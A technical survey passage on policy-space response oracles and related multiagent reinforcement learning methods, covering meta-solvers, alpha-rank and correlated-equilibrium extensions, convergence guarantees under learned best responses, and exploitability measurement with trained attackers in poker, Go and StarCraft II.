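Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) gives every past best response the same weight. Double oracle recalculates the weights in each round, but its guarantee assumes exact payoffs and exact best responses. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a framework that covers both approaches. PSRO estimates payoffs by simulation, learns responses with deep reinforcement learning, and allows different ways of weighting past policies.

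### The loop

Each player starts with a population of one policy, which acts at random. Each round then has four steps:

1. Simulate games between all combinations of stored policies that have not yet met, and enter the average payoffs in a table.
2. Apply a meta-solver, which turns the table into a mixture for each player.
3. For each player, train a new policy against the other players' mixtures. At the start of every training game, draw one stored policy for each opponent and keep it fixed until the game ends.
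4. Add the new policies to the populations.

As in fictitious self-play, fixing the opponents turns step 3 into a single-agent problem, so any reinforcement-learning algorithm will do. The learner doesn't know which policy it faces, but a network with memory can gather evidence about it during the game.

The first two steps come from empirical game-theoretic analysis. Researchers use it to study games too large to write down, such as bidding in automated auctions, by simulating a few strategies against one another and analysing the payoff table as a small game. Bighashdel and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Schvartzman and Wellman that came close to PSRO. The study used reinforcement learning to find responses to the payoff table's equilibrium, but it stored values in tables instead of using deep networks and ran for only a few rounds.

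### Older methods as special cases

Suppose an opponent has $K$ stored policies and one more in training. The opponent's mixture is then a list of $K+1$ weights, from the oldest policy to the one in training. Lanctot and colleagues recover four earlier methods by choosing these weights:

| Method | Weights |
|---|---|
| Iterated best response | $(0, \dots, 0, 1, 0)$ |
| Independent reinforcement learning | $(0, \dots, 0, 0, 1)$ |
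| Fictitious play | $(1/K, \dots, 1/K, 0)$ |
| Double oracle | An equilibrium of the restricted game, then 0 |

In independent reinforcement learning, all players learn at once and each treats the others as part of the environment.

The weights for fictitious play are right only if the population keeps duplicates. Suppose both players of rock-paper-scissors have stored rock and paper once each. The best response to an equal mixture of the two is paper, so a player who discarded duplicates would never find scissors. If every repeat of paper counts as a new entry, paper's share grows, and scissors becomes the best response once there are more than twice as many copies of paper as of rock. In PSRO, each of those repeats requires a full training run. Double oracle avoids them by immediately putting all the weight on paper.

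### Why every policy keeps some weight

Double oracle has the opposite weakness. It may give most stored policies no weight, so the new policy never trains against them. Lanctot and colleagues warned that in a zero-sum game, the learner then gets no practice in situations that equilibrium opponents never enter. They also warned that in other games, it may learn to respond to one equilibrium when its eventual opponents play another.

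They therefore gave every policy a minimum probability of $\gamma/(K+1)$. The minimums add up to $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.4$ the meta-solver can freely distribute only the remaining 60% of the probability. They tried the minimum with two standard regret-based algorithms and with a new meta-solver, projected replicator dynamics.

Replicator dynamics is a model from evolutionary biology in which strategies that do better than average become more common. If $A$ is the first player's payoff table and $x$ and $y$ are the two mixtures, the weight of the first player's policy $k$ changes at the rate

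$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = x_k\big[(Ay)_k - x^{\top}Ay\big].$$

The bracketed term is the policy's payoff minus the mixture's average payoff. The second player's weights change in the same way. Because the rate is proportional to $x_k$, a policy whose weight has fallen close to zero recovers very slowly, and one whose weight is zero stays at zero.

The projected version takes a small step along these equations. If any weight is then below the minimum, the method replaces the mixture with the nearest one whose weights are all at or above the minimum. With four policies and $\gamma = 0.4$, the minimum is 0.1. If a step gives the weights $(0.65, 0.25, 0.08, 0.02)$, the projection changes them to $(0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10)$.

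Because of the minimum, the projected mixture can't match an equilibrium of the restricted game that excludes some policies, so double oracle's convergence proof no longer applies. Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* that the projected dynamics had no guarantee of their own. They add that replicator dynamics can be chaotic even in very small games, which makes it hard to decide when to stop the simulation. Many other meta-solvers have since appeared.

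### Deep cognitive hierarchies

PSRO trains its policies one after another, and each new network may have to relearn basic skills. Lanctot and colleagues therefore built a parallel version, deep cognitive hierarchies (DCH). The name refers to a model of human reasoning in which people at each level respond to a distribution over people at lower levels.

The user fixes the number of levels, $K$, in advance. With $n$ players, $nK$ processes run at the same time, and each trains one policy for one player at one level. Level 0 acts at random. A process at level $k$ trains against a mixture of the opponents' policies from levels up to $k$, while adjusting its own player's mixture. It periodically saves its results to a shared disk and loads the other processes' latest saved results. These are always slightly out of date, so DCH only approximates PSRO.

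DCH also does without the payoff table, which has $K^n$ entries. Each process keeps a running average of what its player's policies have earned in sampled games and updates the mixture from that. It stores copies of up to $nK$ policies and some small tables, so all the processes together store on the order of $n^2K^2$ items. With ten policies per player, the two formulas give:

| Players | PSRO: $K^n$ | DCH: $n^2K^2$ |
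|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 400 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 2,500 |
| 8 | 100,000,000 | 6,400 |

The comparison overstates DCH's saving, because many of the items DCH stores are whole neural networks, while each entry in the table is a single number. The saving matters only with many players. Lanctot and colleagues' experiments had two or three players, so DCH helped them mainly by letting them train all levels at once.

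### Laser tag with unfamiliar partners

The first experiment tested whether agents that learn together come to depend on each other's habits. Lanctot and colleagues repeated the same two-player training several times, changing only the random seed. They then paired every first-player policy with every second-player policy, including those from other runs, and played 100 games per pair. If $\bar D$ is the average total reward of pairs that trained together and $\bar O$ that of pairs from different runs, the proportional loss is

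$$R = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}.$$

They called the effect joint-policy correlation. A loss of zero means that the policies do just as well with strangers.

The main test was a game of laser tag on a grid. An agent sees 17 spaces ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind, and can move, turn or fire a beam of light. Hitting the other agent twice earns a point and sends the victim back to a starting position. The victim loses no points, so the game isn't zero-sum. The DCH agents had ten levels.

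| Map | Independent, together | Independent, re-paired | Loss | DCH, together | DCH, re-paired | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% |
| small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |

The published losses for small3 don't match the published averages, which imply losses of about 61% for independent learners and 13% for DCH. Either way, DCH removed most of the loss on every map. Independent learners did worst on the largest map, where an agent sees the smallest share of its surroundings.

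In two other games, collecting apples and reaching a destination, independent learners lost at most about 2% of their reward when re-paired, so DCH had little overfitting to correct. DCH agents earned less than independent learners in both, with 140 against 147 in the apple game and 90 against 109 in the destination game. Training against a mixture can evidently lower reward somewhat when overfitting isn't a problem.

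Lanctot and colleagues also tried using only the top-level policy instead of the mixture. The loss rose to 14.7% on small2 and 27% on small3, which they took as evidence that the mixture matters. But on small4 it fell to 11.8%. Adding levels had a clearer effect, at least at first. On small4, the loss fell from 24.6% with three levels to 15.6% with five, but only to 15.0% with ten.

As with NFSP's poker matches, a small loss here does not imply low exploitability, because nobody trained the strangers to beat these particular policies.

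### Leduc poker against NFSP

The second experiment compared the exploitability of PSRO and DCH with that of NFSP in Leduc poker. PSRO ran for at most 20 rounds. The learners could attempt illegal actions, which brought a penalty and a random legal move, so they also had to discover the rules. Lanctot and colleagues removed the illegal actions before measuring exploitability in the ordinary game.

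PSRO and DCH improved faster than NFSP at first, possibly because their mixtures were better training targets than NFSP's equal weighting of past policies. They then levelled off, and NFSP eventually reached lower exploitability. In the two-player game, DCH levelled off at the highest exploitability of the three, perhaps because its processes used outdated copies of each other's policies.

Lanctot and colleagues explain the difference by the way PSRO and DCH mix policies, which is only at the start of a game, by drawing one complete policy. NFSP trains a network on the average behaviour at each information state, so it can learn more accurate probabilities deep in the game tree. Only a few of PSRO's 20 or so policies may reach a given point after a long sequence of bets, and the player's behaviour there mixes only those few. XDO later removed this restriction by mixing at every information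 state.

Against fixed opponents, the ranking reversed. PSRO and DCH won more than NFSP against a random player and against two players based on 500 iterations of counterfactual regret minimisation, one of which always took its most likely action. This was despite Lanctot and colleagues tuning NFSP separately to win against such opponents. They suggest that PSRO's policies, having trained against many flawed opponents, had learned to recognise and exploit flaws during a hand. On this view, PSRO approximates equilibrium less precisely but wins more against weak players.

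The minimum weight seems to have helped. Of the values tried in DCH, $\gamma = 0.4$ gave the lowest exploitability, although it forces the mixture to keep using old and weak policies. A value of 0.1 was best for winning against fixed opponents. Projected replicator dynamics gave lower exploitability than the two regret-based meta-solvers.

### More players and general payoffs

The PSRO loop can also run on games with more than two players or without opposed interests. Choosing a target for the meta-solver is harder in these games, because Nash equilibria are hard to compute and, if players choose different equilibria, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium, as in the Lemonade Stand Game.

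The size of the payoff table is also a problem, because it grows exponentially with the number of players. If each player has ten policies, adding one more per player creates 21 new combinations to simulate in a two-player game and 61,051 in a five-player game. Bighashdel and colleagues list this growth among the open problems of PSRO.

Two extensions of PSRO replace Nash equilibrium with a target that is easier to compute and can be made unique. One target is based on the direction in which players would keep switching policies, and the other lets players coordinate through a shared random signal.

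### α-rank PSRO

Muller and colleagues used α-rank, which Omidshafiei and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2019 as a way to rank strategies. The method uses a graph with a node for every combination of one policy per player. An arrow leads from one node to another if they differ in only one player's policy and that player would gain from the switch. A random walk follows the arrows, with a tiny chance of going backwards. As that chance shrinks to zero, the walk spends all its time in the graph's sink components, which are groups of nodes that no arrow leaves and in which every node can reach every other. The α-rank distribution is the share of time the walk spends at each node in this limit.

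The graph for a two-player symmetric game needs only one node per policy, with arrows from losers to winners. In rock-paper-scissors, the three actions form a single sink component. If a fourth action beat all of them, it would be the sink component by itself.

The distribution is unique, and computing it only requires solving a system of linear equations. But the system has one unknown for each combination of policies, so it still becomes too large when there are many players.

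The arrows record who gains from a switch but not how much, whereas an ordinary best response depends on the amounts. Muller and colleagues show that this mismatch can stop PSRO too early. In one version of their example, the first player's payoffs are:

| | A | B | C | D | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −10 | 1 | 10 | −0.01 |
| **B** | 10 | 0 | −100 | 1 | −0.01 |
| **C** | −1 | 100 | 0 | −10 | −0.01 |
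| **D** | −10 | −1 | 10 | 0 | −0.01 |
| **X** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

X beats every other policy by a small margin, so α-rank for the whole game puts all its weight on X. Suppose PSRO starts with C. The best response is D, which beats C and so takes all the weight. The best response to D is A, and the best response to A is B. The four policies now beat one another in a cycle, and α-rank gives weight to each. The best response to this mixture is C, because it wins 100 against B. C is already in the population, so the algorithm stops without finding X.

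Their solution is a preference-based best response, which counts victories and ignores their size. In a symmetric zero-sum game, it picks the policy $s'$ that maximises

$$\sum_i \pi_i\,\mathbf{1}[s' \text{ beats } s_i],$$

where $\pi_i$ is the weight of the stored policy $s_i$. X beats all four policies and scores 1, so the oracle now adds it.

Muller and colleagues prove that with this oracle, the population in a two-player symmetric game always reaches the sink component, though it may include only part of that component. If there are no ties, a policy in the sink component beats every policy outside it, so it would score 1 against a population that had not yet reached the component. No stored policy can score 1, because a stored policy that beat every policy with positive weight would have positive weight itself, and it can't beat itself. The oracle must therefore return a new policy.

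In games with a separate population for each player, the algorithm can stop before it reaches any sink component. Muller and colleagues give a three-player counterexample in which reaching the sink component requires adding an intermediate policy that scores lower than one already in the population. The oracle returns the existing policy instead, and the search ends. They fix this by restricting the oracle to policies that are not yet in the population and have a positive score. The population then comes to contain all of at least one sink component.

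These proofs assume a finite game and exact preference-based responses. If a two-player symmetric game has only wins and losses, maximising the expected payoff is the same as maximising the number of wins, so ordinary reinforcement learning can approximate the oracle. With other payoffs, the two objectives may conflict.

A player can reach a sink component and still be easy to exploit. Without X, the α-rank distribution in the example would be a mixture of A, B, C and D, and an opponent who always chose C would win more than 30 per game against it. However, Muller and colleagues prove that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game has a Nash equilibrium that uses only policies from the sink component. α-rank may therefore find suitable policies but give them the wrong weights.

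Muller and colleagues tested the new oracle on random games with up to five players and 30 strategies each. It consistently found more of the sink components than ordinary best responses did. Their two-player poker experiments combined α-rank with ordinary best responses, so the proofs don't cover them. In two-player Kuhn poker, α-rank reduced the distance to Nash equilibrium about as fast as an exact Nash meta-solver. In three-player Leduc poker, α-rank was the fastest, and even equal weights beat projected replicator dynamics for much of the run. That result is weak evidence about the effect of the minimum weight, because they set $\gamma$ to $10^{-10}$, which practically removes it.

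### Joint PSRO

Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021) introduced the second extension, Joint PSRO, in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*. Joint PSRO uses a joint distribution $\sigma$ over combinations of policies, so the players' choices can depend on one another, whereas PSRO normally draws each player's policy independently.

Their example is a junction where two drivers each choose to go or wait. Suppose that going alone earns 1, waiting earns 0, and a crash gives each driver −10. If one driver always goes and the other always waits, that is a Nash equilibrium, but it favours the driver who goes. In the only symmetric Nash equilibrium, each driver goes with probability 1/11. Both then wait at the same time in 83% of cases, they crash in one case out of 121, and each earns 0 on average.

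A traffic light can do better. It tosses a coin and privately tells one driver to go and the other to wait. Neither gains by disobeying, and each earns 1/2 on average. This is a correlated equilibrium. In general, $\sigma$ is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player $p$, every recommended policy $a$ and every alternative $a'$,

$$\sum_{b} \sigma(a,b)\,\big[u_p(a',b) - u_p(a,b)\big] \le 0,$$

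where $b$ runs over the other players' policies. A coarse correlated equilibrium only requires that no player would gain by committing to a fixed policy before hearing the recommendation. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one.

The conditions are linear in $\sigma$, so a linear program can find a solution in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. There are usually many solutions. Marris and colleagues propose choosing the one with the smallest sum of squared probabilities, which is always unique and spreads the weight as evenly as the conditions allow. This solution can still be poor. At the junction, it is an equilibrium in which the drivers crash about 3% of the time and each earn 0. A stricter variant, which makes obeying the signal better than disobeying by as wide a margin as possible, selects the coin toss.

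Joint PSRO has two versions. To reach a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player adds one best response to the other players' joint mixture. To reach a correlated equilibrium, each player needs a separate best response for each policy that the signal might recommend, because each recommendation carries different information about what the others will do. The population can double every round, so Marris and colleagues added only the most profitable response for each player in their experiments.

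The convergence proof is similar to double oracle's. Each round either adds a new policy or ends at an equilibrium of the full game. In the worst case, the number of rounds is exponential in the size of the game.

The basic proof assumes that every player computes every required best response exactly in each round. Marris and colleagues show that the players can take turns instead, as long as no player permanently stops responding and the meta-solver always returns the same equilibrium for the same population. Without the second condition, the algorithm could run forever without adding a policy. Suppose the restricted game has two equilibria, and only player 1 can improve on the first and only player 2 on the second. If the meta-solver picks the first whenever it is player 2's turn and the second whenever it is player 1's, neither player ever finds an improvement.

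All the Joint PSRO experiments used small games with exact payoffs and exact best responses. In three-player Kuhn poker, several meta-solvers reached a coarse correlated equilibrium to within numerical accuracy. The clearest advantage came in a trading game in which two players hold secret items, exchange one signal each and earn a point only if they then propose compatible trades. All the exact coarse-correlated meta-solvers reached the best possible total reward, while PSRO's traditional meta-solvers did not. Joint PSRO also reached the best total in a bargaining game between a smuggler and a sheriff.

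In a two-player zero-sum game, the coarse correlated equilibrium that joint PSRO finds also yields a Nash equilibrium. Let $\sigma$ be a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the first player's average payoff is $w$. No fixed policy gives the first player more than $w$ against the second player's marginal of $\sigma$, and no fixed policy of the second player holds the first player's marginal below $w$. So $w$ is the value of the game, and the two marginals form a Nash equilibrium even if the players draw from them independently. In other games the players need the shared signal, and the guarantee that no player gains by switching to a fixed policy holds only while everyone else follows that signal.

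## What is still guaranteed when best responses are learned

The convergence proofs for fictitious play and double oracle assume exact best responses. NFSP and PSRO replace them with learned approximations, and PSRO also estimates its payoff table. Versions of both proofs allow for errors, but only if the errors are small or shrink over time, and both conditions are hard to check with deep learning.

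### Double oracle with inexact parts

Suppose PSRO trains against an equilibrium of the restricted game, as double oracle does. Let $\hat u$ be its payoff estimates, each within $\delta$ of the true payoff $u$. Let $(x_t, y_t)$ be an equilibrium of the estimated restricted game, with value $w$. The oracle returns responses $x'$ and $y'$, each within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, and the algorithm stops if neither seems to improve on $w$:

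$$\hat u(x', y_t) \le w \quad\text{and}\quad \hat u(x_t, y') \ge w.$$

The first condition limits what any policy could earn against $y_t$:

$$\max_x u(x, y_t) \;\le\; u(x', y_t) + \varepsilon \;\le\; \hat u(x', y_t) + \delta + \varepsilon \;\le\; w + \varepsilon + \delta.$$

By the same argument, no policy of the second player holds $x_t$ below $w - \varepsilon - \delta$. Subtracting one bound from the other gives

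$$\mathrm{Gap}(x_t, y_t) \le 2(\varepsilon + \delta),$$

so exploitability is at most $\varepsilon + \delta$. If the algorithm stops earlier, for example because it runs out of time, the gap may be larger by whatever improvement the two responses still seem to offer.

*Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proves the case with exact payoffs. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) deals with the payoff errors alone. It shows that at an equilibrium of the estimated table, no player can gain more than $2\delta$ under the true payoffs by switching to another policy in the table. This holds for any number of players.

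In a game scored 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, let $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.02$. The gap is then at most 0.14 and exploitability at most 0.07. If there are no draws, an opponent who takes each seat half the time wins at most 53.5% of games.

The payoff error is easier to control. Because $w$ cancels in the subtraction, the bound depends only on the estimated payoffs of the two new responses. Errors elsewhere in the table may lead to a poor mixture and a longer run, but they don't weaken the bound. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 41,500 fresh games per response are enough to keep all the estimates within 0.02 of their true values over 50 rounds, with 95% probability. A similar calculation isn't possible for $\varepsilon$, because it would require knowing the payoff of the true best response.

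The proof that double oracle stops relies on there being finitely many policies, but a network with continuous weights can represent infinitely many. *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (2023) proves that a related algorithm gets within a constant multiple of $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium in infinite games, using only $\varepsilon$-best responses. One of its bounds on the number of oracle calls is exponential in $d/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the game and must be finite. *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (2021) assumes that each player can find a globally optimal best response, which gradient-based training cannot guarantee.

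### When training fails

The $2(\varepsilon+\delta)$ bound cannot be improved in general, as rock-paper-scissors shows. If double oracle starts from rock, both populations contain rock and paper after the first round, and both players always choose paper at the restricted equilibrium. Suppose the next training run gets stuck and returns paper again instead of scissors. Paper earns 0 against paper, which is the value of the restricted game, so the algorithm stops. Scissors would have earned 1, so $\varepsilon = 1$, and the gap is 2, the worst possible.

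The algorithm's output doesn't reveal the failure, because at a true equilibrium the oracle would also return a response that doesn't beat the mixture.

Bighashdel and colleagues give a weaker condition for convergence. In a finite game, PSRO with a Nash meta-solver eventually reaches an equilibrium if the oracle always has some chance of finding a profitable deviation when one exists. The deviation doesn't have to be nearly optimal, since any policy that improves on the restricted equilibrium must be new to the population.

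This condition doesn't provide a stopping rule. If each training run has a 10% chance of finding an improvement, ten runs in a row will all miss it 35% of the time. It takes 44 failed runs to bring that below 1%. In a real game the chance is unknown, and it is probably much smaller than 10% if the improvement requires a long sequence of unusual actions. Bighashdel and colleagues use the term "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium for a result on which such a search has found no improvement, which they explain as "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE".

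### Generalised weakened fictitious play

The matching theorem for fictitious play comes from Leslie and Collins (2006), in *Generalised weakened fictitious play*, and Heinrich and Silver cite it as support for NFSP. Let $\sigma_n$ be the players' average policies after $n$ rounds. The averages change by

$$\sigma_{n+1} = (1-\alpha_{n+1})\,\sigma_n + \alpha_{n+1}\,(\beta_{n+1} + M_{n+1}),$$

where each player's part of $\beta_{n+1}$ is within $\varepsilon_n$ of a best response to $\sigma_n$, and $M_{n+1}$ is an error in the averaging step. Ordinary fictitious play has $\alpha_n = 1/n$ and no errors. The theorem requires three things:

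- The response errors $\varepsilon_n$ tend to zero, at any speed.
- The step sizes $\alpha_n$ tend to zero, but their sum is infinite.
- The averaging errors cancel out. Over any stretch of rounds whose step sizes add up to at most a fixed $T$, the weighted sum of the $M_n$ must become negligible as the run goes on.

Under these conditions, the averages approach the equilibrium set in two-player zero-sum games, potential games, and generic two-player games where one player has only two actions. "Generic" excludes games with special coincidences among the payoffs. The averages may keep moving within the set, as they do in Moon's examples.

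The proof compares the averages with a continuous path that always moves from the current policies towards a best response. Because the step sizes sum to infinity, the averages can follow this path as far as necessary, and they stay close to it because the steps and errors shrink. In the games covered, such paths lead to equilibria.

The theorem gives no convergence rate, so it doesn't bound how exploitable the average strategy is after a given amount of training. No single polynomial rate could hold for all zero-sum games, because for any such rate there are games where even exact fictitious play converges more slowly.

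The step sizes can be larger than in ordinary fictitious play. The theorem still applies with $\alpha_n = 1/\sqrt{n}$, for example, which gives recent responses more weight. It doesn't apply with a constant step size, which is in effect what NFSP's memory used in limit hold'em once it began to favour recent records.

Leslie and Collins also proved a version in which the players learn their responses. Each player sees only their own rewards, keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, and gradually shifts towards the actions with the highest estimates. With suitable step sizes, the players try every action often enough for the estimates to become accurate, so the errors vanish and the theorem applies. In a two-action game, the policies spiralled towards the equilibrium over ten million rounds. The proof covers only games with one decision per player and a separate estimate for each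 action, so it does not apply to a neural network playing poker.

### Errors that do not vanish

*Robustness Properties in Fictitious-Play-Type Algorithms* (2016) extends the theory to a wider class of algorithms, including those where players update at different times. The extended theory still requires the response errors to shrink to zero.

Matching pennies shows how a constant error can affect the result. Suppose the stakes are 1 and each player repeats the same action until switching would gain more than $\varepsilon$. A network that starts from its previous weights might behave this way if it is insensitive to small differences. Let $a$ be the share of heads minus the share of tails in the first player's past choices, and $b$ the same for the second. The duality gap of the average strategies is $|a| + |b|$.

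The first player wants to match, and would gain $2|b|$ by switching to the better action. They therefore switch only when $b$ has passed zero by $\varepsilon/2$, and the second player is late in the same way. Late in the run, play follows a continuous path. Suppose the first player switches to tails when $a = R$ and $b = -\varepsilon/2$. Both averages then move towards tails, at rates $-1-a$ and $-1-b$, until $a$ reaches $-\varepsilon/2$ and the second player switches. By then the size of $b$ is

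$$R' = 1 - \frac{(1-\varepsilon/2)^2}{1+R}.$$

The same thing happens in each quarter of the cycle, so the size settles where $R' = R$, which gives

$$R^2 = \varepsilon - \tfrac14\varepsilon^2.$$

The gap therefore stays close to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it stays at about 0.1, while the double oracle bound with exact payoffs is 0.02. Fictitious play with these players would need $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0004 to match that bound.

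The difference arises because a nearly best response can be a completely different action from the best one, which can push the average in the wrong direction. *On the Convergence of Model Free Learning in Mean Field Games* (2019) describes a similar difficulty in mean field games, where each of a very large number of players responds to the behaviour of the whole crowd. The paper shows that learning errors average out under fictitious play if the approximate responses also produce nearly the same crowd behaviour as exact ones. Without that condition, the errors must shrink faster than $1/n$.

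Errors do less harm if the response changes smoothly. A smoothed best response gives every action some probability, with more for actions with higher payoffs. With entropy smoothing of strength $\tau$ and $m$ actions, its expected payoff is at most $\tau \ln m$ below the best. If each player's policy is a smoothed response to the other's, the gap is at most $2\tau \ln m$.

In *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2023), Chen, Zhang and colleagues use smoothed best responses for players who observe only their own payoffs. In a stochastic game, the players' actions affect which state comes next. The number of samples needed grows as the inverse square of the target accuracy, apart from a bias that remains because of the smoothing. *Two-Timescale Q-Learning with Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2023) extends this approach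 to linear function approximation, where each value estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features. Deep networks learn their features during training, so the analysis doesn't apply to them.

### Adding noise to exact fictitious play

Heinrich and Silver tested the effect of errors directly. They took XFP, which runs exact fictitious play on the game tree, and made one part of it inexact at a time.

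XFP computes best responses by working backwards through the game tree and passing back the value of the best action at each decision. Heinrich and Silver modified this step to use the value of a random action instead with probability $\varepsilon$. Exploitability was higher with more noise, but it kept falling at every noise level they tried.

Extensive-form fictitious play (XFP) was also tested with a constant step size in place of the averaging weight $1/T$. Smaller steps were slower at first but eventually reached lower exploitability. The runs seemed to level off instead of diverging. A step size of 1 turns XFP into iterated best response, which did not converge.

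The tests suggest that fictitious play still works with moderate errors, though less well. But random noise is probably less harmful than the errors of a trained network, which may miss the same bluff in every round. The noisy runs were also still improving when they ended, so they don't show where exploitability would settle under a constant error.

### What networks can represent and remember

Longer training can't remove an error that comes from the network's design. If a small network can't distinguish two situations that call for different actions, $\varepsilon$ can't fall below some positive value.

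Even with exact best responses, convergence to an equilibrium may not be guaranteed when the policy is a neural network. In *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent*, Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues (2019) compute an exact best response to each player's policy, then adjust the policy to do better against it. They prove that this method finds an approximate equilibrium when the policy is a table of probabilities. For a neural network policy, they show only that it approaches a local optimum, where no small change to the weights improves the worst-case payoff. The networks still did better than the tables in two of the four test games.

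NFSP also needs a network to imitate the average policy. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) shows that a small imitation error does not, by itself, limit exploitability. A network might copy an equilibrium policy perfectly except in one situation that almost never arises in the training games. Its average error would be tiny, but an opponent who can bring about that situation may exploit the network in every game. NFSP is partly protected because its opponents use their own best responses in a tenth of the training games, so the data include some of the situations an exploiter would seek out.

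The network's training data are also a limited sample. In Leduc poker, NFSP's supervised-learning memory held 2 million records. If a situation accounts for one record in 10,000, the memory holds about 200 examples of it, however long the run lasts. If the agent bluffs there a third of the time, the share of bluffs in the memory will typically be off by about 0.03. Reservoir sampling replaces only half the records each time the run doubles in length, so an error can persist for a long time before it changes. Leslie and Collins's theorem requires such errors to cancel out.

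### Assumptions in the latest theory

Recent convergence theorems for PSRO still do not address these problems. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train several candidate responses in each round and keep the one that most reduces the population's exploitability, defined as the lowest exploitability that any mixture of its policies can achieve. They prove that the method reaches an equilibrium in finitely many rounds if one candidate is always the response that some convergent meta-solver would have produced and that candidate wins any tie.

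The proof assumes that every best response is exact, including the ones used to measure the populations. In practice, shared neural networks supply both the candidates and the measurements. Zhang and colleagues adjust the selection score to make it less sensitive to measurement errors, but their theorem gives no bound on the size of those errors.

### Measuring exploitability with a trained attacker

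Computing exploitability also requires a best response. Rudolph and colleagues computed exploitability exactly for five large games, but in most large games researchers freeze the agent and train an attacker against it, which gives only a lower bound.

In *Approximate exploitability*, Finbarr Timbers and colleagues checked how close this bound comes to the truth. Their attacker combines a neural network with a tree search. It knows the frozen agent's policy and uses it to work out how likely each hidden card is, but it doesn't see the cards themselves. They tried it on policies whose true duality gap they could calculate:

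| Game | Policy under attack | True gap | Gap found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | Random | 1.56 | 1.47 | 94% |
| Liar's dice | Policy-gradient agent | 1.58 | 1.53 | 97% |
| Leduc poker | Random | 4.74 | 4.07 | 86% |
| Leduc poker | Policy-gradient agent | 4.78 | 4.46 | 93% |
| No-limit hold'em, few bet sizes | Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 100% |
| No-limit hold'em, few bet sizes | Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 69% |
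| No-limit hold'em, few bet sizes | Random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 99% |

The hold'em figures are in big blinds per game. The attacker did worst against a very simple opponent, a player who always calls. Local best response, an older attacker designed for poker, found 99% of the gap against that player because its built-in rule assumes that the opponent will call. It found only 65% against the random player. It is therefore worth running several different attackers and reporting the highest figure.

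An attacker that finds no weakness may simply have failed to start learning, and chess provides a clearer example of this. The attacker learned to beat an early version of a chess program modelled on AlphaZero, but not versions with at least twice as much training. Timbers and colleagues think that it never won a game against them and so had nothing to learn from. The program was still far from perfect, since with search it could beat the chess engine Stockfish at level 5 but not at higher levels.

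This kind of measurement also takes a lot of computation. In Leduc poker, an exact best response takes 30 microseconds to compute, while the trained attacker takes 150 seconds. The large experiments used 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day.

Results from a fixed attacker design are hard to interpret when the agent changes. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The researchers trained small deep Q-learning attackers against successive versions of it. The attackers won about 1 point per round against an early version and less against later ones. Solly may have become less exploitable, or its weaknesses may have become harder for a small network to find. The researchers describe their figures as lower bounds.

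PSRO faces a further risk if the attacker uses the same learning algorithm as the response oracle. An algorithm that cannot discover a certain bluff during training will probably miss it during evaluation too, so the population will look closer to equilibrium than it is.

Even the lower bound is lost if nobody can simulate new games. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Wellman, 2026) adapts PSRO to a fixed set of recorded games, with between 500 and 2,000 in the bargaining experiments. The researchers train several networks to predict how the game works and run PSRO on the predictions. A response that wins in the predicted game might not win in the real one, so they penalise actions on which the networks disagree. They note that in this setting it is generally infeasible even to check whether a solution is an equilibrium.

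### Attackers against Go programs

Strong Go programs can have hidden weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. Timbers and colleagues trained a strong program in the style of AlphaZero, and their attacker learned to beat it almost every time. Giving the program more time to search delayed the attacker's learning but didn't prevent it. The attacker led the program to pass, ending the game, while the attacker's dead stones were still on the board. Human players would have removed those stones and given the program the win, but computer Go's scoring rules counted them.

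*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes attackers that won more than 97% of games against KataGo, a leading Go program, at superhuman settings. The attackers did not play Go well, but they tricked KataGo into serious blunders, and their wins did not depend on such odd play being scored in their favour. If they won that often with both colours, KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.94 out of a maximum of 1. Human experts could learn the attack and use it without a computer's help, and it also worked against other superhuman programs.

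Versions of KataGo trained to defend against the attack still had the weakness, much as double oracle can remain fully exploitable after it adds a best response.

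## League training in StarCraft II and other large systems, from 2019

In a game as large as StarCraft II, nobody can compute a best response or check how close a learned response comes to one. To build its program AlphaStar, DeepMind trained a league of agents at once, some of them only to find weaknesses in the others. AlphaStar reached the top rank of human players in 2019. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how it worked.

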